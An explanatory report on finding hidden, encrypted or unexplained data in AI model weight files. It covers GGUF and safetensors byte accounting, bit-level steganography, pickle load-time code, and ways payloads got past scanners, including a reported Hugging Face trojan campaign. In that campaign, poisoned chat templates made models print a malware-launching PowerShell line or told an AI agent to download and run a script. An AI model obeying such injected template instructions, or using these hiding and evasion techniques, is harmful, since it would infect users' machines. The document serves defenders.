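# Detecting hidden, encrypted and unexplained binary content in AI model weight files

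## What a model weight file contains and where foreign data can hide

A model weight file, or checkpoint, holds the numbers that make up a trained model and a description of how they fit together. Training sets these numbers, called weights, through many small adjustments, and a large language model has billions of them. At two bytes each, seven billion weights fill 14 gigabytes. Nobody reads such a file the way a programmer reads source code, and nobody can say what value any single weight should have. A weight file can therefore also carry a payload, which is content unrelated to the model, such as a program, an encrypted archive or a copy of private records. Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) note in *GrayShield* that public repositories deliver checkpoints on a single request without inspecting the numbers inside. Searching for a payload draws on malware analysis and on steganalysis,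 the statistical search for data hidden inside other data.

### From the file to the model

A model weight file stores weights in tensors, which are named blocks of numbers, such as the matrix for one layer of the network. The loader is the software that reads the file and builds the model from it.

GGUF, a common format for sharing language models to run on personal computers, is an example of how the parts work together. According to its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a file starts with a short header containing the letters GGUF, a version number and the counts of tensors and metadata entries. The metadata follow as key-value pairs, such as the model's architecture, name and licence. A table then lists each tensor's name, dimensions, number format and offset, which is the distance in bytes from the start of the data area to the tensor's first byte. Zero bytes pad the file to a multiple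 of 32 bytes, or of another length set in the metadata, and the tensor data take up the rest.

Suppose the table lists a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers. The loader multiplies the dimensions to get 16,777,216 numbers of two bytes each, then goes to the offset and reads 33,554,432 bytes. It treats those bytes as the matrix, whatever they originally represented. The specification describes the data area as "arbitrary binary data corresponding to the weights of the model".

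The other relevant format is safetensors, which the company Hugging Face designed. Its layout is even simpler: a header in JSON (a text notation for structured data) followed by the raw numbers. The code sample in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows that a program can fetch one tensor by name, or a slice of one, without loading the rest of the file. Ordinary use of a model never requires anyone to examine the whole file.

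### How a file stores one weight

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. Each number has a sign, an exponent that fixes its order of magnitude, and a mantissa that holds the digits within that magnitude. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in current language models, keeps the sign and all 8 exponent bits but only the top 7 bits of the mantissa. In both formats an ordinary number has the value

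(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127),

where the 1 before the point takes up no space in the file.

Take a weight of 0.15625. It equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, and 1.25 in binary is 1.01. The sign bit is 0, the exponent field holds 124 (because 124 − 127 = −3), and the mantissa begins 01 and continues with zeros. Flipping the last mantissa bit gives these values:

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value |
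|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | 01111100 | 01000000000000000000000 | 0.15625 |
| FP32, last bit flipped | 0 | 01111100 | 01000000000000000000001 | 0.1562500149… |
| BF16 | 0 | 01111100 | 0100000 | 0.15625 |
| BF16, last bit flipped | 0 | 01111100 | 0100001 | 0.1572265625 |

The flip adds 2⁻²⁶ in FP32, roughly one ten-millionth of the weight, and 2⁻¹⁰ in BF16, which is 1/160 of the weight. An attacker could overwrite the lowest 16 bits of the FP32 number and still change it by less than one BF16 step. The same flip makes a larger absolute change in a weight with a larger exponent.

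Flipping other bits changes the weight much more. Flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.15625, and flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 5 × 10³⁷, which would wreck almost any network. Much of the work on hiding data in weights therefore concerns low-order-bit substitution, which overwrites the least significant mantissa bits of many weights.

Uncompressed models can hold a lot of foreign data before their accuracy suffers. *StegoNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested four uncompressed image classifiers and found that 16 to 21 of the 32 bits in each weight could be used this way. AlexNet, an older image classifier with a 227-megabyte file, had 152 megabytes of usable space. The study found no such spare capacity in heavily compressed models. Such compression usually includes quantisation, which rounds weights to a small set of levels so that they can be stored in fewer bits,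 often 8 or 4. Each remaining bit then has more effect on the model's output.

These measurements come from FP32 networks that are small by present standards. They overstate how much data each weight can hide in a BF16 language model, because BF16 has only 7 mantissa bits. But the number of weights has grown much faster than the precision has shrunk. One hidden bit per weight in a model with seven billion weights amounts to 875 megabytes, more than enough for most programs. The payload would occupy one sixteenth of all weight bits, a share called the embedding rate.

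### Obfuscated, encrypted and unusual content

Three words often run together when people describe suspicious content in a file, and they support quite different conclusions.

Obfuscated content is disguised, but a known transformation recovers it. Compression is a simple example. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a Windows program that its author had compressed with Deflate, the method zip files use. Compression removed every byte pattern that a virus scanner could have recognised, but a defender who tries Deflate decompression on the right bytes recovers the program and can show what it does.

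Encrypted content is unreadable without the key, even to someone who knows the encryption method. A defender without the key can at best establish that a block of data is present and that the model does not use it. The defender can only guess at the contents until they find the key or the code that uses the key. Good encryption and good compression both produce bytes that look random, so measures of randomness such as entropy cannot distinguish an encrypted archive from a compressed one.

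Unusual content in a weight file is content that nobody has yet explained. It may be left over from a conversion tool or belong to a number format that the scanner does not recognise. In GGUF files, it may also be additional data stored under metadata keys that developer communities have added, which the specification allows. The usual way to explain an unusual block of bytes is to find the tool that wrote it.

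*Stegomalware* (Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of malware hidden in innocent-looking files, distinguishes steganography, which conceals that a message exists, from cryptography, which scrambles a message but leaves it visible to an eavesdropper. An attacker can combine the two by encrypting a payload and then spreading it over the low bits of the weights. The defender then has to find the payload without knowing what it looks like, and cannot read it once it is found.

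### Payload and extractor

Hidden bytes need a separate piece of code, the extractor, to collect them, put them in order, undo any disguise, and save or run the result. Without it, the computer multiplies and adds bytes hidden in a tensor like any other weights, and bytes in parts of the file that no loader reads stay on the disk. The extractor's location varies widely among published attacks.

Liu and colleagues put the extractor, the code that reads out the payload, in the model package. Their prototype altered the function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities. The altered function watched for a chosen input, then assembled and ran the payload. They inserted it through insecure deserialisation, a weakness that lets code run while a loader rebuilds objects from a file. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) instead assume that a separate program is already on the target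 computer, where it fetches the model and reads out the payload by rules agreed in advance. In the case Düzgün describes, the extractor was a command the model printed in its replies for the user to run.

An attacker can extract private data from a model's weights without running code on the victim's machine at the time. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes a dishonest supplier of training software whose customer trains a model on private data. The supplier never sees the training run, but once the customer publishes the model, the supplier downloads it like anyone else and reads the private data out of the weights on its own machine.

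Detection can target either the payload or the extractor, and which is easier to find depends on the case. A payload may be encrypted and scattered over millions of weights, whereas an extractor has to be runnable code, which is comparatively short and legible. Finding an extractor in the file is enough reason to reject the file, even if nobody locates the payload. But if the extractor is on another machine or arrives weeks later, only the payload can be found. This is also a reason to use sanitisation, which changes a file to destroy any payload while keeping the model working, because it works even against extractors that the defender has never seen.

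### Three hiding places

Some weight files contain instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and the loader carries them out. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. Python's *pickle* documentation warns that malicious pickle data can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling", that is, while the loader is reading the file. PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, uses pickle by default. Safetensors was created mainly to remove the need for pickle, according to the format's documentation, *Crate safetensors* on Docs.rs. A safetensors file has no executable content, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* page explains, so loading one cannot run code from the file. For formats that do allow code, a defender can list the instructions without running them and check whether they call anything that rebuilding a model does not require.

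Foreign data can hide in bytes that no loader reads. A loader reads tensor data only from the ranges listed in the tensor table, so anything outside those ranges has no effect on the model. Safetensors once had this weakness too. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the format, found that its software did not properly check the header against the size of the data, so anyone could append data to a file and the file stayed valid. The auditors warned that an attacker could use this to build a polyglot, a single file that two programs accept as two different formats. The current rules require the header to account for the entire data area. Düzgün reports that GGUF loaders ignore surplus bytes. To find unaccounted bytes, a defender can add up the sizes of the header, metadata, tensors and required padding, and subtract the total from the length of the file.

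A payload can also be hidden in the weights themselves. Banning code and gaps doesn't prevent this, because a file with a payload in its tensors breaks no rule of its format. Every 32-bit pattern is a valid FP32 value, counting those reserved for infinity and "not a number", and safetensors does not check tensor values even for those, according to Docs.rs. A defender can test whether the bits have the statistics of ordinary weights, but this gives a probability at best. If the defender has a trusted copy of the same model, a bit-by-bit comparison shows exactly which weights differ.

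Metadata do not fit neatly into this division. A loader may read a key without using it, so a properly declared field can still hold foreign data. Some values are small programs, such as the chat template, which formats a conversation before the model receives it. A complete check therefore has to examine both what the metadata contain and how much space they take up.

### A short history

Research on hidden content in weights began with data theft. In 2017 Song and colleagues stored training data in the lowest bits of a model's parameters, in their signs, and in values that a modified training procedure had correlated with the secret data. They recovered 70% of the 10,000 training documents from one text classifier, which was as accurate as a normal one. In December 2020 Liu and colleagues hid malware in parameters instead, making 836 test files from 13 image models and 16 known malicious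 programs. In July 2021 Wang and colleagues used much larger payloads. They fitted 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte AlexNet, which reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. These were all laboratory studies, but in November 2026 Düzgün reported a working trojan, a program that gives an outsider remote control of a Windows computer, inside model files that anyone could download from Hugging Face. The trojan was appended after the last tensor, whereas the earlier studies hid their payloads in the weights.

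## Bytes that belong to no tensor

Byte accounting subtracts a file's expected length from its actual length. It would have exposed the trojan that Düzgün found, regardless of what the trojan looked like. It needs only the file's length and its opening part, usually a few megabytes out of several gigabytes.

The bytes of a file of length L are numbered from 0 to L − 1. The header, metadata entries, tensor table rows, tensors, and runs of padding that the format requires each occupy an interval of these numbers. A byte is unaccounted if it lies outside all of these intervals. Unaccounted bytes may be harmless, and a payload can also sit inside one of the intervals, so the count of unaccounted bytes is only a starting point.

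### Accounting for a GGUF file

A GGUF header is always 24 bytes long (professor-moody, *GGUF Format*), but no field in it gives the total length of the metadata or of the tensor table. A scanner has to read both one entry at a time, using the lengths and types in each entry to find where the next one begins. T is the position where the tensor table ends.

The tensor data start at the next multiple of the alignment, A, which is normally 32. Teaching material from the University of Freiburg describes rounding up as dividing the position by A and, if there is a remainder, adding A minus the remainder to the position.

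Next the scanner calculates how many bytes each tensor needs. Quantised formats need more care than 16-bit ones because they store weights in blocks. The 8-bit format Q8_0, for example, stores 32 weights in a 34-byte block, with one byte for each weight and two for a scale. The loader multiplies all 32 weights by this scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in this format therefore needs 524,288 blocks, or 17,825,792 bytes. If the scanner doesn't have the block size for a new format, it can't calculate the tensor's size and should report that rather than estimate the size.

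With these figures the calculation is short:

start of data D = A × ⌈T / A⌉

expected end E = D + the largest (offset + size) of any tensor

trailing bytes = L − E

Suppose the tensor table ends at byte 1,000, the alignment is 32, and the file has two tensors, of 4,096 and 2,048 bytes. Dividing 1,000 by 32 leaves a remainder of 8, so the file needs 24 bytes of padding and the tensor data starts at byte 1,024. The tensors end at byte 7,168. The file is 12,007,168 bytes long, so 12,000,000 bytes follow the last tensor.

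| Bytes | Length | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999 | 1,000 | Header, metadata and tensor table |
| 1,000 to 1,023 | 24 | Padding |
| 1,024 to 5,119 | 4,096 | First tensor |
| 5,120 to 7,167 | 2,048 | Second tensor |
| 7,168 to 12,007,167 | 12,000,000 | Nothing |

The header explains 7,168 bytes and leaves 12,000,000 unexplained.

Many conversion tools pad the last tensor too, so up to 31 zero bytes may legitimately follow it when the alignment is 32. Two rows of the table may also legitimately point to the same data. A scanner that only adds up tensor sizes counts those bytes twice, which can hide a real gap elsewhere in the file. It can avoid this by sorting the intervals by starting position and going through them in order, recording each gap and overlap separately.

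The scanner must also read the header by the same rules as the loader. In a demonstration file posted on Hugging Face, the Python library gguf-py takes different bytes as tensor data than llama.cpp, the program behind much of the software for running GGUF models.

### Why safetensors rejects surplus bytes

A safetensors file begins with an eight-byte number, N, the length of the JSON header that follows. For each tensor, the header lists a number format, a shape and the offsets where its data start and end. Everything from byte 8 + N onwards is tensor data.

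When the official safetensors library opens a file, it sorts the tensors by starting offset. The first has to start at 0, and each later one exactly where its predecessor ends. The library multiplies out every shape to confirm that the tensor has the right length. Then it checks that

8 + N + (end of the last tensor) = L.

If the same two tensors are stored in a safetensors file with a 992-byte header, the file must be exactly 8 + 992 + 6,144 = 7,144 bytes long. If an attacker appends 12,000,000 bytes, the length no longer matches and the library returns an error instead of a model. This is why Düzgün describes the trick as specific to GGUF. Older versions of the library lacked an adequate length check, and programs that parse the format with their own code may still lack one. It is therefore worth opening an unfamiliar file with the official library first.

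The attacker can still satisfy the equation in two ways. One is to put the data in the header's free-text field, since the library accepts headers of up to 100 million bytes. The other is to declare the 12,000,000 bytes as a third tensor.

### The Mir2k models

Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese account of Düzgün's report, 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories, containing 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scan downloaded only the header and the end of each GGUF file, and it analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then checked the hits by hand and excluded security tests and research samples, which left five malicious repositories from two accounts.

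The account Mir2k was created on 22 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) counts fourteen repositories under it, twelve of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" language models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November.

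Both files contained the same Windows program, named ollie, after the last tensor. It is 11.47 megabytes long, including a 10.25-megabyte copy of Tor, which it uses to contact its operator anonymously. The program steals passwords saved in browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. In one model file it was uncompressed and followed by about half a megabyte of filler. In the other, Mir2k had compressed it with Deflate.

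For the first few days the files could do no harm by themselves, because their chat templates contained no extractor. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates added a hidden instruction to every conversation to begin each answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user copied and ran that line, it would unpack the program from the model file and start it. ThreatRoundup notes that the first version of the line depended on where the user had saved the model and the second did not, so Mir2k was evidently still improving the attack on the day of the scan.

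This order of events matters for anyone who checks files only once. Someone who inspected the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it, although the trojan was already there. Byte accounting would have produced the same result on both days.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model with no program attached. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the model's template inserted a false system instruction telling an AI agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is not publicly known. Every byte in these files belonged to a valid part of the file, so byte accounting alone would not have flagged them.

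By 27 November the five repositories had 2,428 downloads, of which 1,946 were for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the three from timdedid. The total had been 1,502 a day earlier. Faisal gives 2,807 for 28 November, by which time Hugging Face had disabled all five. Downloads are not a count of victims, although the title of Düzgün's report uses the word "victims" for more than 2,400 of them. One person can download a file several times, and many who downloaded a Mir2k model will never have run the printed command. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) makes this point and adds that the number of infected computers is unknown.

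Local Model Watch marks the case as unconfirmed because most of the public information about it comes from Düzgün's own analysis. Some outside evidence supports that analysis. Cornelißen queried Hugging Face on 29 November and found the five repositories disabled. A copy of the timdedid model was still available that day from Ollama, a program and library for running models locally, and its cryptographic fingerprint matched the one in Düzgün's report. The match confirms that the timdedid file existed and had spread to a second site, but it is not an independent test of the trojan.

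### Why scanners missed the program

ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged the live files. The pickle scanners had nothing to examine because GGUF files contain no pickle data. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had already pointed out that the scanners on Hugging Face searched only for malicious code embedded in models. Those scanners therefore could not detect a poisoned chat template.

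File size is another obstacle. As Cornelißen reads Hugging Face's documentation, the site scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

The form of the payload defeated other checks. Some quick scanners read only the last few kilobytes of a file, where appended data usually sit. In the uncompressed copy, they would have read only filler, which took up the last half megabyte. The compressed copy contained no byte sequences that signature matching could recognize. It is less clear why a full antivirus scan would miss the uncompressed copy. The program may have been too new to have a signature, or the engines may have treated a large file that starts with the letters GGUF as plain data.

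None of this affects the subtraction. The program and its filler left nearly 12 million unaccounted bytes in the first file, about as many as in the example above. Deflate compression left fewer in the second file, but it cannot shrink data by much more than a factor of 1,000, so at least 11,000 bytes must have remained, and padding could explain only 31 of them. Encryption would not have helped Mir2k either, since encrypted bytes take up just as much room.

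Byte accounting also requires little enough downloading to run on a whole model hub. A web server gives a file's total length along with any part of it, so a defender can calculate the surplus after fetching only the header. Reading the end of the file, as Düzgün's scan did, helps only to identify the surplus bytes.

### Data hidden in padding and empty blocks

An attacker who expects byte accounting has to put the payload somewhere the header accounts for. Düzgün reproduced hiding the payload in two such places in the laboratory, neither of which had appeared in the real attacks. Local Model Watch describes both.

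Padding is one place to hide data. Its length depends on the file's alignment, which is a metadata value. *GGUF Alignment Overflow PoC*, a repository on Hugging Face, documents that llama.cpp and gguf-py set no upper limit on the alignment. If the example file had an alignment of 4,194,304 instead of 32, its tensor data would start at byte 4,194,304, and the preceding 4,193,304 bytes would count as required padding. They could hold hidden data without making the total wrong. A scanner can easily catch this by flagging any alignment far above 32 and checking that the padding is all zeros. The zero check also covers ordinary padding between tensors, where up to 31 bytes at a time could add up to a few kilobytes in a model with hundreds of tensors.

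The other place to hide data is inside the weights. In the Q8_0 format, the loader multiplies each block of 32 stored integers by a common scale. If the scale is zero, all 32 weights are zero whatever the integers are, so 32 of the block's 34 bytes can hold other data. The tensor still has the right name, shape and length, so checking that every byte belongs to a tensor will not reveal the hidden data. The sign to look for is a zero scale with nonzero integers, because a converter would normally write zeros for the integers too when a block contains only zeros.

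A converter can produce the same pattern innocently if it calculates the scale in FP32 and then stores it in 16 bits. If all 32 weights in a block are smaller than about four millionths, the stored scale rounds to zero while the integers keep their values. A few such blocks in a model with very small weights are therefore weak evidence of hidden data. A long unbroken run of them would be much harder to explain, particularly if the integers, read in order, begin with the signature bytes of a known file type.

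Düzgün also appended a ZIP archive to a GGUF file. The resulting polyglot loads as a model, and Python can import code from it as an archive. This works because programs recognise a GGUF file by its opening letters, which the UK's National Archives list in their register of file formats under *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, whereas a ZIP reader starts with a directory at the end of the file. The archive lies after the last tensor, so the ordinary sum reveals it.

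Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for hidden data and suspicious templates without running anything in the file. It can also build a new GGUF file from the old one. Local Model Watch explains that the new file leaves out the bytes after the last tensor and the excess padding. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026) that the tool also replaces a malicious chat template. Düzgün states that it cleans the zero-scale blocks as well and leaves the weights unchanged. The integers in such a block have no influence on its weights, so a tool can overwrite them with zeros without changing what the model computes.

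No outside test of gguf-radar has appeared. Cornelißen did not try it and recommends reading its code before running it in isolation, because the project had been public for only two days. A rebuilt file also has a different cryptographic fingerprint from the download, so anyone who may need the original as evidence should keep it.

Düzgün's survey of Hugging Face covered only the beginnings and ends of GGUF files, which is enough to find templates, odd alignments and appended programs. It would not have found zero-scale blocks in the middle of a tensor. PyPI's *c4nary*, another tool that checks the structure of GGUF files, deliberately reads no tensor values, so it would miss them too. The count of five repositories therefore includes only attacks that these checks can reveal.

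### Appended data with an innocent explanation

Local Model Watch reports that the case has led to calls for model hubs and loaders to reject GGUF files with extra data after the last tensor. This seems reasonable for GGUF, since the format has no use for that space. The same rule would reject many harmless files if it were applied to every model format.

In TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for running models on phones, a model that sorts photographs needs a list of labels. Google's own tools pack such files into a ZIP archive and append it to the model. To a byte scanner this looks just like Düzgün's polyglot, but the model's metadata list the attached files. A defender can open the archive, compare its contents with the metadata, and check whether a file called a label list really is one. The defender also needs to account for the rest of the archive, because ZIP readers tolerate unexplained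 bytes before and between the entries.

Mozilla's llamafile project combines llama.cpp and a model's weights in one file that runs directly on several operating systems. Each llamafile contains an executable program by design, so a scanner that searches model files for executables will flag every one. A defender has to check that the executable part matches a release Mozilla has published, and can put the GGUF file inside through the usual accounting. If the program doesn't match any release, the whole file deserves the same caution as unknown software, because running a llamafile means running that program.

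HDF5 is a general format for scientific data that the machine-learning library Keras long used for its models. An HDF5 file may begin with a "user block", which can contain anything and which HDF5 software skips. Its size is 512 bytes or any larger power of two. MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, uses the block for a line of text that identifies the file. Keras normally writes no user block, so a large one in a Keras model would be odd. HDF5 files can also have gaps in the middle. When a program deletes a dataset, the old bytes often stay in place until someone repacks the file, so a gap may just contain an earlier version of the same weights.

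In each of these formats, a defender has to know which tool wrote the file and what surplus bytes that tool normally leaves, because the number of surplus bytes alone is weak evidence of hidden content. Surplus bytes are unusually strong evidence in GGUF files, where they have few innocent explanations.

Oversized metadata are a related problem, although every byte in them belongs to a declared field. Total size is a poor guide because legitimate metadata can be large. A language model's vocabulary may have 150,000 entries. GGUF stores an eight-byte length before each entry, so with an average of seven bytes of text the list alone takes up 2.25 megabytes. The rules for splitting words add more. Examining the fields one by one works better. The vocabulary should match the one that the model's original maker published, and a licence text should be readable and no longer than licences usually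 are. If an unknown field takes up several megabytes, the examiner should look for the tool that wrote it. Loaders offer only partial protection. The llama.cpp loader limits the length of metadata strings and lists, but gguf-py has no such checks, according to a vulnerability report on Hugging Face.

### Declared tensors that the model never uses

The simplest way to evade byte accounting is to label the payload as a tensor. An attacker adds an entry to the tensor table with a plausible name, and with a number format and dimensions that match the payload's length. The file then has no unaccounted-for bytes. Both safetensors and GGUF allow this.

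To catch this, a defender compares the table with the model's architecture. The metadata of a GGUF file give the architecture and its main dimensions, which determine the tensors the model needs. Llama 2 with seven billion weights has 32 layers. Each layer has nine tensors: four matrices for attention (the step in which the model relates words to one another), three for the network that follows, and two small sets of scaling factors. The layers therefore hold 288 tensors, and the vocabulary table, the output matrix and a last set of scaling factors bring the total to 291. Every tensor's shape is fixed too. A layer's matrices, for example, must be 4,096 by 4,096 or 4,096 by 11,008. A tensor with an unknown name has no role in this model, and one with a known name but the wrong shape would stop it from working.

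Some loaders already make part of this comparison. The main llama.cpp program counts the tensors it has used and stops with an error if the file contains more. PyTorch's standard loading function rejects unexpected tensor names unless the programmer switches the check off. Hugging Face's Transformers library only prints a warning about unused weights and continues, and people who load many models soon learn to ignore the warning.

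Duplicate tensor names can make data unreachable even when each name is legitimate. Another report on Hugging Face describes a GGUF file with two tensors of the same name at different offsets. Ollama's reader accepted the file and always returned the first tensor, so no request by name could reach the second. llama.cpp and gguf-py reject such a file. A scanner should check that names are unique before it compares them with the names the architecture expects.

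Surplus tensors can also be innocent. GGUF versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights have 292 tensors instead of 291, although the architecture field is still "llama". The model uses the extra tensor, a list of 64 numbers, to adjust how it handles positions in long texts. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, came with 14 billion weights for predicting several words at once, and much of the software that runs the model skips them. These weights take up far more space than any known trojan, but they are what the maker says they are. The comparison therefore depends on an up-to-date list of the tensors in each model family. For a new architecture, the maker's original release is the best reference available.

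Part of a tensor can also go unused even when its name and shape are correct. Developers often enlarge the vocabulary table to a round number of rows because computers process it faster. The seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model has 152,064 rows for 151,665 vocabulary entries. The remaining 399 rows have 3,584 numbers each, which at two bytes a number comes to 2.9 megabytes that no input text uses. The rows have the position and length that the architecture requires, so a defender has to examine the numbers themselves to find out whether they are ordinary weights.

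## Code that runs when the file is loaded

A PyTorch file normally contains instructions as well as weights, and the loader runs the instructions first. An attacker can add instructions that run when someone loads the file, without having to persuade anyone to copy a command, as Mir2k had to. Byte accounting does not flag the added instructions because they are in a part of the file where instructions are expected, so a defender has to read them.

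### The pickle machine

Pickle stores an object as a program for rebuilding it. A small interpreter called the pickle machine runs this program. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. The machine keeps its intermediate results on a stack and takes the most recent item off first. The Python documentation's *pickletools* page shows the program for the pair (1, 2). After a line with the format version, the machine puts 1 and then 2 on the stack, replaces them with a pair, saves a reference to the pair in case a later instruction uses it, and stops. The item then on top of the stack is the loaded object.

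Nothing in that program can do harm. The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, as Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) points out. But to rebuild more complicated objects, it also needs to import and call code, and it can do this with any function or class installed on the computer.

PyTorch usually saves weights in an ordered dictionary, a Python object that pairs each tensor's name with its contents. An empty one gives this program:

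| Byte | Instruction | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 2 | Notes the format version |
| 2 | GLOBAL collections OrderedDict | Imports OrderedDict from the module "collections" and puts it on the stack |
| 27 | BINPUT 0 | Keeps a note of it |
| 29 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Puts an empty list of arguments on the stack |
| 30 | REDUCE | Calls OrderedDict with those arguments |
| 31 | BINPUT 1 | Keeps a note of the result |
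| 33 | STOP | Returns the dictionary |

A scanner checks for GLOBAL and REDUCE, and for STACK_GLOBAL, a newer instruction that takes the import's name from the stack. The import here is one that a model file needs. If GLOBAL instead named a function that runs system commands, a program of about the same length would be an attack. An import can do damage even if the program never calls the imported function, because Python runs a module's top-level code while importing it.

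A pickle cannot define new functions, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, so it can only refer to those already on the computer. This restriction is weak because Python has a built-in function that runs any text as a program. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes a PyTorch file that used such text to collect information about the victim's system and send it away. The text was encoded in base64, which turns data into ordinary letters and digits, so a search for suspicious commands would have found none. A scanner should look for the pickle's reference to whatever runs the text, because the pickle needs that reference and base64 does not hide it.

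A current PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. The pickle is an entry called data.pkl, and other entries hold the weights as raw numbers. The loader runs data.pkl to find out which tensors exist and how to arrange the numbers. Any instructions that someone has added to data.pkl also run at that point, with the same permissions as the user's Python program.

### Reading a pickle without running it

Most scanners, including PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, compare a pickle's imports with a list of forbidden functions. Such a list is hard to complete because Python's libraries contain many functions that pass their arguments on to a dangerous function, and an attacker can call one of these instead. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library. To test this, the company uploaded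 a pickle to Hugging Face that could fetch a different model from the internet and load it instead of the original. No scanner on the site detected it.

Some functions are hard to classify as safe or dangerous. For example, getattr, which looks up a part of an object by name, is useful to attackers, but the Transformers library also writes it into the training-settings files it saves automatically. A scanner that checks only function names has to pass both uses or flag both.

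A scanner with a list of permitted functions does not need to know every attack. Fickling, Trail of Bits' free tool, now has such a list, which its developers compiled from 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's most popular repositories. They admitted an import only if it could not run code, read or change parts of objects, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. In their test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The malicious files were clean files with added payloads, so the test does not show whether an attacker who studied the list could find a mistake in it. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories much like those used to build the list, so the 99% is probably too high for models from less common libraries.

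The main drawback of this approach is that it blocks legitimate models that use an unlisted function. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, tried to reduce this problem by deriving a separate list for each machine-learning library from the library's source code. Their tool blocked all 84 malicious models in their collection and loaded 201 of 252 ordinary ones, so it still refused about a fifth of the ordinary models. An attacker can also try to misuse the functions that a list permits.

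Tracing records what a pickle program's instructions would do. Fickling does this with its own version of the pickle machine, which records each import and call instead of performing it and writes the result as a short, readable Python program. A pickle program has no conditions, so a full trace covers the only path it can take. But the trace doesn't show what happens inside library functions. The reader still has to find out what an unfamiliar function does, and its effect may depend on the time of day or the computer's name. When Fickling's safety check finds nothing, it warns that the file may still be unsafe.

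Ohayon and colleagues replaced the lists with a classifier trained to separate malicious from harmless pickles by the share of each kind of instruction in the file. They tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of malicious files a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The classifier scored 90.0%, while four existing tools, including Fickling and ModelScan, scored between 7.2% and 62.8%.

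Those scores look hard to reconcile with Trail of Bits' figures for Fickling. Fickling has an older check as well as the new list, which may explain part of the difference. False alarms also lower F1 quickly when malicious files are rare. In a set like this one, a tool that caught all 79 malicious files but also flagged 100 of the 648 harmless ones would score only 61%. The classifier also has a weakness, because an attacker can change the shares by adding harmless instructions.

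### When scanner and loader disagree

All these methods assume that the scanner sees the program the loader will run. In January 2025 the software security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face for which this was not true. It disclosed the technique on 6 February under the name nullifAI (ReversingLabs, 2025).

The two files were 7z archives instead of ZIP archives, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open 7z archives either, so a victim would have had to unpack the files some other way. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a trial of a new method than a finished attack, but the malicious code in them was real. Each pickle began by opening a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the victim's computer, and the pickle data broke off shortly afterwards.

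To test the effect of the break alone, ReversingLabs then made a pickle that creates a small text file, and a copy with one stray byte just before the final instruction. PickleScan flagged the intact pickle, but for the copy it reported an error and no dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when it loaded the copy, but only after creating the text file. PickleScan had checked that the whole program was valid before looking for dangerous calls, whereas Python runs each instruction as it reads it. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report and changed PickleScan to examine broken pickles.

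*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic search for such gaps in PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's online version of PickleScan and an online scanner from the security company Protect AI.

They first analysed the source code of five widely used libraries and found 22 routes by which a loader can reach a pickle, each a different sequence of unpacking steps. For example, Joblib, a library for saving Python objects, can read a pickle under six kinds of compression, and PyTorch still reads an old archive format that it no longer writes. They then tested each route with an obvious system command that all four scanners recognise in a plain pickle. No scanner found the command on 19 of the routes. The best scanner handled the other three, but not all of them completely.

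Next they looked for malformed files that make a scanner stop with an error while the loader carries on. They found nine kinds, and seven of them got past all four scanners. Six of the nine work because the scanners use Python's standard ZIP library, which rejects some files that PyTorch's own ZIP reader accepts.

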